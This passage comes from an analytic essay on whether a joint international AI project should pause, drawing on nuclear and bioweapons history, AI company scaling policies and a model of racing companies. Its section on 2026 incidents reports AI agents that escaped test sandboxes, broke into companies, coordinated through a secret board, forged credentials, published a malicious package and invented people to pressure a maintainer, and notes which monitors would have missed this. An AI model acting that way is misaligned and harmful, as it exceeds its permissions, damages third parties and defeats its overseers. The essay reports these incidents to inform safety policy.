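In the Intelsat-style design, leaving would free the United States from the other founders' veto over the AI's aims and new deployments. Whether that made its program less safe would depend on how the other founders would have voted. They might have approved an unsafe model because they wanted it quickly for their hospitals and armies, or because they did not understand the risk.

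A single country also has its own checks, and its government can stop a powerful model without a vote by other countries. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of its release. But a government running a national program would have to restrain itself rather than a private company, probably while its leaders were demanding faster progress.

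Strong internal vetoes are rare in today's AI companies. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' approval. A joint project that gave a safety board real power to stop work would improve on both companies. A national program could create such a board too, but its head of government could abolish that board more easily.

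More participants can also make a project worse. Forethought says bureaucracy is one of the main drawbacks of an international project compared with a purely American one. Bureaucracy could make the project fall behind, or cause incompetence that leads to AI takeover. Security would also be harder to maintain with more countries involved. One of MacAskill's main hesitations about an international project is that it might make worse decisions.

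The design limits this problem by letting the United States make ordinary decisions alone, but that also removes much of the protection the other members are supposed to provide. If engineers found that a model was misusing its access to the data centers, someone would need to be able to shut it down without consulting nine governments. A slow vote would be much more useful if they wanted to deploy the model's successor. A joint project could plausibly be safer than a national one if it handled shutdowns and deployments separately, but it could well be more dangerous if it required broad agreement for everything.

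### The break-ins of 2026

Incidents in 2026 give a better idea of how safe a well-staffed project would be. In July, OpenAI agents trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They coordinated the attack through a secret message board. An unreleased research model carried out most of it, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. In a separate test, another internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

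Anthropic's four incidents began with a mistake in setting up the tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a practice machine and were told they had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. That failed, so it found a free email service and used it to open an account on PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python software, where it published a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

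Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

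Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated misbehavior this serious. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning would have led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions in real time did reliably catch this kind of behavior. A joint project that planned to have AI systems monitor one another would therefore need to choose those systems carefully.

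Government oversight did not prevent a similar incident in Britain. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents took unauthorized actions online during an AI Security Institute evaluation. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs, according to 张 (2026) in the Xinhua report *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions clearly outside the test's limits, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and the actions did no real harm.

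Chinese models have behaved in similar ways. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular.

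None of these incidents amounted to loss of control. In Anthropic's cases, each model was still working on its assigned task, and none tried to hide what it had done. But the incidents happened at companies with large safety teams, and the Intelsat-style design would hire one or more such companies, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the joint project's AI. The project would therefore start with their methods and flaws. If the United States then left, the same contractors might continue the work for it with the same engineers. In that case, the American program would differ from an unpaused joint project mainly in who directed it.

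The companies at least found and reported these failures. A secretive program might have just as many without outsiders hearing of them, so a clean public record would be poor evidence that it was safe.

### Windscale

Britain's early nuclear program is an example of a country having to continue a joint project's work alone. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs in the US-led Manhattan Project. In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act ended most of that cooperation. Britain decided in January 1947 to make its own bomb. It built two reactors at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, to produce plutonium, and tested a bomb in October 1952.

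The British engineers knew a good deal from the war but lacked the Americans' experience of running large reactors. They chose air cooling for safety. The American reactors at Hanford were cooled by water and could have run out of control if the water failed, and the British could not find a site remote enough for that risk. But a fire in an air-cooled reactor could send radioactive material straight up the chimney.

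By 1957 the government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could stop it, and Windscale was making tritium for the weapon as well as plutonium. Neutrons cause energy to build up in a reactor's graphite, and the operators periodically released it by heating the core. In October they heated the first reactor, then heated it again because they thought the release was incomplete. They had no detailed manual for the procedure, and their instruments did not measure the hottest parts of the core. On October 10 they found the reactor on fire, and the next day they put the fire out with water.

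The fire spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside, and the authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland. Later estimates attribute up to about 240 cancers to the fire. Filters at the top of the chimneys kept the contamination from being much worse. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them late in construction, after he heard about radioactive particles near an American reactor. An official review later found that the organization was short of qualified staff and that responsibilities were unclear.

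Like a departing member, Britain took home what its scientists knew, lost contact with its former partners' work, and ran a thinly staffed program in a hurry. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan also kept the full report on the accident secret because he feared it would damage his efforts to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. Congress changed the law to allow this cooperation in 1958, and the report came out thirty years later.

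However, Britain had not left the joint program over a pause. The Americans had shut it out, so its government was not selected for carelessness. The joint program also had serious accidents. At Los Alamos, the physicists Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin received fatal doses of radiation in 1945 and 1946 in experiments with the same plutonium core. In its first few years, the program's Hanford plant released well over ten times as much radioactive iodine as the Windscale fire, mostly in normal operation and without telling the people who lived downwind.

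### Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons program is a better example of what secrecy does. The Soviet Union was an original party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. It nevertheless kept a large secret program and expanded it. In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

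Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. That year the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson took a team to the city. The team showed in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending about four kilometers downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died along the same line as far as 50 kilometers away. Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples, which confirmed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

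Because of the secrecy, doctors in the city did not at first know what they were treating, and scientists elsewhere could not learn from the accident. A national AI program might also hide an accident to protect its lead or to avoid giving rivals an excuse to act. Hiding an escaped model could be even more dangerous, since other countries might need to protect their own computers within hours.

But the Soviet Union never left the convention, so it was closer to a member that stays in a joint project while cheating at home. It also had no joint laboratory to leave. The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet program got no outside review through membership. A joint AI project without inspections would have the same weakness.

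The American biological weapons program, which was also secret, had fatal accidents too. Two workers at Fort Detrick, its center, died of anthrax in the 1950s, and a third died of Bolivian hemorrhagic fever in 1964. The United States ended the program in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Sverdlovsk is therefore good evidence that secret programs can have serious accidents and conceal them, but it does not show how much safer a shared program would have been.

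## The same argument applied to a pause by one company

AI companies similarly argue that if one of them paused, its rivals would carry on, some with weaker safeguards, and the world might end up less safe. This argument is better documented than the objection to a joint pause, and one company has rewritten its safety policy because of it. People who accept it for companies may also accept it for a joint project, so it matters how similar the two cases are.

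### How Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarizes the original promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards fell behind, the company would have to stop. By 2025 the promise included the exception Hastings-Woodhouse noted, which applied if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead.

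Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise in February. The company reasoned that the total danger depends on several developers, so a rule about one developer's models can fail to address it. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

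The first reason applies only to a company with better safeguards than its rivals. If xAI paused, it would leave the race to developers that the Future of Life Institute grades higher on safety. The second depends on money and technology, because a company that falls behind has less revenue to spend on research and weaker models to study.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic thinks any developer of AI that can automate AI research should make a strong argument that nobody, including state-backed thieves and the developer's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, full logs of its critical development work, systematic alignment tests and published risk reports.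 It writes that it cannot guarantee by itself that AI this advanced will be safe. The policy therefore describes an adequate standard of safety but allows Anthropic to continue without meeting it.

The policy puts conditions on that freedom. Suppose Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but justifies continuing partly because other developers pose the risk anyway. In its risk report, Anthropic must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report.

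### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix on competitors commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It would then delay training and release until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

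A third commitment applies when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Neither commitment covers the most awkward case, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. The first applies only if Anthropic has no close rival, and the second only if no rival is careless. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

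Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the commitment for a company in the lead. It adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. This promise is weak, but it means the company has not ruled out stopping alone.

The July version also redefines "highly capable". In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The new definition applies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also applies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, with the automation of research as a plausible cause.

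On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. In the securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company bases its decision on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done. On November 9 the company had written that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that those models posed little risk of catastrophe.

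Anthropic therefore expects the kind of AI its commitments cover. But it probably has no duty to delay, because that duty would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar exceptions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

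### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called for the whole field to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is his fear that more capable agents that behave as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

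He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning resembles the case for letting a joint project get near its threshold before pausing.

Amodei proposes three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. In that step, the company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He notes that this would need government support because parts of it are legally difficult. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

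*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a short comment on the essay, reports an earlier remark by Anthropic that a pause by one lab would change who was in front but would not create the wider deliberation the company thinks is missing. This claim is milder than the one in the scaling policy, because a pause that only changes the front-runner is ineffective, while one that lets developers with the weakest protections set the pace is harmful.

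The legal difficulty is antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted a waiver from the US government, and that Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Just over a week later, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

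Critics also doubt that the companies should run a slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it. A rule that slows everybody can benefit the leading company by preserving its lead. That is a good reason for somebody else to write the rule, but it doesn't suggest that a slower pace would be worse.

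*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. A "speed limit" would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. To improve its security and alignment, it has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing a policy framework on the speed of development.

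Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Only the first reason concerns rivals, and a joint project that included China would largely answer it. The other two would count against a pause even if every developer took part.

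### Reactions to the training delay

Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time for later training stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause.

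A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% when another company does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. In this view, a careful company should go no slower than the others while asking for a rule that slows them all.

Amodei also wants to stay near the front because of what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a safety practice is workable and other companies copy it to attract staff and customers. He accepts that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is a poor trade if even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate, as he believes. Amodei says the strategy still works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for keeping the lead.

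### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project replied to Amodei on December 1 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland welcomes the essay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough.

He would therefore reverse the usual order and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down.

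Lifland supports a waiting period, but he thinks 60 to 90 days would not slow progress nearly enough and wants a longer one. The table gives the median delays from the AI Futures Project's model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

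The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The estimates for 14 days assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The ranges around the medians are wide in both cases.

The six-week pretraining delay has a much smaller effect. In the model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is smaller mainly because other research continues during the delay. A company can therefore announce a long-sounding pause that hardly slows its progress, and a joint project could do the same if it stopped training runs but let its scientists keep looking for better algorithms.

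The two sides disagree most about how much safety work remains. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, democratic countries' lead might give them much of the time they need. If the work takes many years, a purely American slowdown ends either in a deal with China or in a race from a weaker position. The opening pause that Lifland proposes is less risky, because a few months would use up only part of the United States' lead. Losing that part would still matter if China used the talks to catch up.

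### What one company's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three equally matched companies. Each devotes a fixed share of its compute to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. The model covers development from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe in any company's program destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, the companies compete for commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

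Slowing down gives safety research more time but costs a company part of its chance of winning. Gan therefore asks how much danger an extra month of development must remove before a company will accept the delay. Call the number of companies N, the monthly discount rate d, the prize's share of everything at stake p, and the effect of a head start on the odds s. A company that chooses its own speed accepts the month only if it cuts the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, by at least

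Nd + s(N − 1)p.

Under a common rule that sets one speed for everybody, the month only has to cut the hazard by d, because everyone arrives later together and nobody loses the prize by waiting. In Gan's example, where N is 3, d is 0.25%, s is 0.075 and p is 0.5, the hurdle is 8.3% for a company acting alone and 0.25% under the common rule. The contest for leadership accounts for 7.5 points of the difference. The other half point arises because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

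The three racing companies put half of their compute into capabilities research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that maximizes their joint profits cuts this research to 0.06% of compute. Development then takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. If the rule can add at most 12 months, it can reasonably lower the risk only to 47%.

The next table compares a company that slows down alone with a rule that holds all three to the same research share.

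| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Total risk if one company slows | Total risk if all three slow | Part of the common rule's benefit that one company achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One company's restraint achieves only a quarter to a third of what the common rule does, but it still lowers the total risk in every row. By Gan's formula for combining the hazards, if one company slowed to 0.06% and its rivals kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75% to about 61%. The rivals' own slowdown removes another four points, but their response depends on the assumptions. After one company slows slightly, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they have at stake, and speed up if it is small.

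These results do not fit Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe, partly because Gan treats all the companies as equally careful. But even if the company that stops were half as dangerous as each of its rivals, and so contributed a fifth of the total hazard, removing it would lower the risk from 75% to about 67%, as long as the others did not change. The total would rise only if the rivals sped up, lost safety knowledge they would have got from the careful company, or won a race whose winner ends the danger from everyone else. RogerDearnaley's numbers rely on the last of these, since he counts only the program that finishes first. Much of the disagreement about lone pauses is over whether each racing program adds its own danger or only the winner matters.

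The numbers describe a scenario in which the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project and Gan chose the effect of a head start so that the companies would put half their compute into research. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, so the gap is much smaller. The model also keeps each company's research share fixed, so it can't represent a company that stops for six weeks and then resumes.

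Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits but set no limit on speed. If the audits led every company to put 25% of its compute into safety, they would race harder in response, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. The same safety effort under a common rule would cut it to 4%. A voluntary promise to slow down together would not hold in the model, because each company would gain by breaking it.

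### How a joint project differs

A joint project resembles Gan's common rule more than it resembles one restrained company. The table compares the two kinds of pause.

| | One company | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Already racing | A member that may leave because of the pause, and any outsiders |
| Control over rivals' inputs | None | May hold most of the compute and can deny it to a member that leaves |
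| Position after stopping | Risks losing revenue, staff and influence | Governments can keep paying for safety work on its best model |
| Rivals' safety | Visible in their present models and policies | A forecast about a program that does not exist |
| Power to slow others | Persuasion, limited by antitrust law | Binding rules for its members |

The first row makes the greatest difference. A lone company's rivals will develop dangerous AI whether it pauses or not, so its decision may matter fairly little. RogerDearnaley's figures imply a 20% risk if Anthropic develops such AI first and 40% if another company does, the same as c and k in the earlier break-even example. Suppose Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first if it continues and none if it pauses. The risk is then 33% if it continues and 40% if it pauses, a difference of only seven points even on assumptions that favor the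 argument.

A joint project without serious rivals has more to lose than a single company from a pause that fails, and much more to gain from one that works. With the same values, a pause can lower the risk from 20% to 5% if everyone stays, or raise it to 40% if a national program reaches the threshold. The company argument in effect treats a dangerous rival as certain, so applying it unchanged to a joint project means setting x, the probability that a national program reaches the threshold, to 1. For a joint project, x has to be estimated from evidence about the members, and in this example a pause reduces the expected risk only if x is below 0.43.

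The argument that a company loses influence by pausing applies only weakly to a joint project. Anthropic needs customers, and customers may prefer a rival's newer model. A joint project's members could keep its data centers and safety researchers working on the model that caused the alarm. A member might lose patience, however, especially if its government had promised voters new medicines or faster growth.

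The claim about the weakest protections also does not apply unchanged to a pause by one company. Outsiders can compare Anthropic with its current rivals, though imperfectly, while a member that left the joint project would start with the project's own model and methods.

Anthropic's rule for a company in the lead supports a joint pause. A joint project with a monopoly would have a highly capable model and no competitor close to one, so under that rule it would have to delay until it could show that it had contained the danger, or until it lost its lead. The second condition resembles an agreement to restart early if a member breaks away. So someone can consistently defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone and want a joint project to stop.

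Gan finds another way to remove the incentive to race. If every company published its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and companies would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Members of a joint project share their findings similarly, so none of them gains a private lead by urging the others to hurry. If a member leaves, the shared program splits and the race resumes. Even so, two racing companies carry a 53% risk in the model, compared with 75% for three, so a project that broke in two could still be safer than a commercial race among more companies.

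### When a large rival stays outside

The argument about a pause by one company applies best to a joint project when a major AI power never joins. The Intelsat-style design leaves China out of the founding group, so the project might face a rival that was already racing before any pause. If the members paused, that rival could catch up.

Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of 39% for the total risk if two of his three companies adopted the coordinated pace and the third kept racing at its old speed. The reduction in risk would be about half that from a rule for all three, and nearly twice what one company achieves alone. The third company might change its speed in response, so the true risk could be higher or lower.

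Much then depends on the length of the pause. If the project has the 6 to 12 months over China that Amodei describes as the usual maximum for American companies, a three-month pause fits within its lead, but a five-year pause does not unless China agrees to stop too or the members can hold it back. Suppose the outside rival has a 10% chance of reaching the threshold first if the project continues and a 30% chance if it pauses. With c at 0.20 and k at 0.40, continuing carries a risk of 22%. A very effective pause that leaves r at 0.05 lowers the total to about 16%, while a token pause that leaves it at 0.18 raises the total to about 25%. An outside rival is therefore a strong reason to use any pause well, but not enough to decide whether to pause.

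If the United States stayed out of the joint project, the project would be much more like a lone company. The multinational project that Abecassis and colleagues propose for middle-sized powers would have only a small share of the world's compute. It could not outpace the United States after a pause or deny it chips, so its pause would change the total risk about as little as a company's would.

If the United States joined a project and later left, the project would end up in a similar position. The remaining members would face a rival that was already racing with more compute than they had, so the company argument would apply to whether they should stay paused. It would not apply to whether they should pause in the first place, because the United States would still be a member then and the others could influence whether it stayed.

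## Sound uses of the argument and uses as a pretext

Anyone who wants to keep developing AI can claim that somebody worse would otherwise take the lead. Whether the claim is true is a separate question from whether the speaker believes it. A company that profits from staying ahead may be right that its rivals are less careful, and a scientist with nothing to gain may be honestly mistaken about what a foreign government is building.

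A speaker's motives matter most when listeners can't check the claims themselves. Outsiders can count large data centers, but only a government knows whether it would leave a joint project over a pause, and only its intelligence services have seen the secret evidence about its rivals.

### If somebody else would do it anyway

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the general form of the argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". People use this excuse to claim either that their own contribution is too small to matter or that somebody else would do the same thing if they refused.

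Glover answers the first claim with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit still does his share of the harm. The same reasoning applies to small reductions in risk. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves eight million lives on average.

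The second claim is harder to answer. If a replacement is certain and would do equal harm, refusing does not directly prevent any harm. Glover replies that refusing can have side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse. The replacement may also be less certain than the speaker suggests. In a joint project, the replacement would be a member that might not leave.

The objection to a joint pause rests on a stronger claim, that the replacement would be worse. Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons, but a laboratory that develops them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought George could have good reason to refuse anyway, because his convictions should count for something. Convictions are a weaker reason for a government, which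 acts for millions of people who would have to live with the result.

Even if only results count, it makes sense for George to take the job only if he holds back once he is there. Similarly, a company or joint project that continues because others would be more reckless must stay more careful than they are, and it will face the same temptation to hurry as they do.

### Five tests

When people oppose a joint pause because a member would leave, their argument depends on x, the chance that a national program reaches the threshold before the pause has achieved its purpose. If they are sincere, their other positions should depend on x too.

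1. **Do they name conditions under which they would pause?** Someone who thinks x is too high should be able to describe a situation in which it would be low enough. In the earlier example of a very effective pause, that was anything below 0.43. The test can miss a speaker who names an impossible condition, such as proof that no secret program exists anywhere. It can also be unfair to a negotiator who has good reason not to reveal terms in public.

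2. **Do they support measures that would make a pause safer?** Inspections and denial measures can lower x. A speaker who opposes the pause and also everything that would make it workable probably has another reason. It may be a good one, since inspections can expose military secrets and sabotage can start a war. Support for chip controls proves little by itself, because they also help a country that only wants to win.

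3. **Do they estimate who would leave and how fast that country could build?** Nobody can ever disprove the claim that "someone will race". A named country and a number of months give other people something to check. But precise numbers can come from poor evidence, and officials cannot always publish good evidence.

4. **Would they accept the same reasoning from a rival?** If fear of a rival justifies racing, it justifies the rival's racing too. A speaker can reasonably answer that the two governments would use superintelligence very differently. That is an argument about domination, though, and it needs its own evidence. Even a speaker who thinks the rival's reasoning is wrong should expect the rival to act on it.

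5. **Do they drop the argument when the threat recedes?** This is probably the most revealing test, because dropping the argument means giving up something they wanted. It works only after the fact, however, and people who carry on may have found a new and better reason.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists, including Edward Teller, responded by calling for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against this in a report on October 30.

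Six members wrote that an American program would not deter a Soviet one, and that America's atomic bombs would be an adequate answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting all countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably tell if another country broke the pledge and approached a test.

President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the issue, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. His advisers said they could, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice.

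Truman's question left out when the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb and what it would do if the United States held back. American scientists did not yet know how to build one themselves. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design only in early 1951. As Arneson describes it, the decision does badly on the tests about conditions and estimates. Despite this poor reasoning, Truman was right about the main fact, because a Soviet team had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948.

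Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later examined how delaying the hydrogen bomb would have affected the United States, in an article in *Scientific American* (1975) and in his book *The Advisors* (1976). The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in November 1955. In York's worst plausible case, Soviet work goes as it did, and the United States starts in earnest only after a smaller Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953. He concluded that the United States would still have had a hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union or soon afterwards, and a large stock of powerful atomic bombs in the meantime. York thought the Soviet program would more likely have been slower without American tests to spur it on.

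The Soviet threat was therefore real, but by York's account waiting would have done the United States little harm. He wrote with hindsight, and officials in 1950 could not have known how long the Soviet work would take. His conclusion also depends on American atomic bombs, which would have protected the country while it caught up. A country that fell behind in superintelligence might have no such protection. York's case supports a pause only if the other countries could recover from a rival's head start.

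### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missile numbers were precise but seriously wrong. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, a National Intelligence Estimate that drew on photographs from new spy satellites put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25, fewer than the United States already had.

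Self-interest played some part. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. But people also had honest grounds for fear, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A rival that exaggerates its own strength can persuade sincere people to race against it. Members of a joint project would face this problem if one of them threatened to build AI alone and exaggerated how fast it could do so.

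The American buildup continued after the missile gap disappeared, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in a September 1967 speech that the Soviet Union had the industry to expand its force quickly in 1961, so American planners had to prepare for that. He conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

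McNamara's explanation is the best defense of carrying on after a threat recedes, because a rival with large factories can become dangerous again. It also supports spending more to find out what the rival is doing. Satellites took about a year to settle a question that politicians had argued over since Sputnik. Inspections in a joint project could settle such questions before a dispute over a pause, if the members agreed to them early enough.

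### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, helped to develop the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. He described this reasoning in "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

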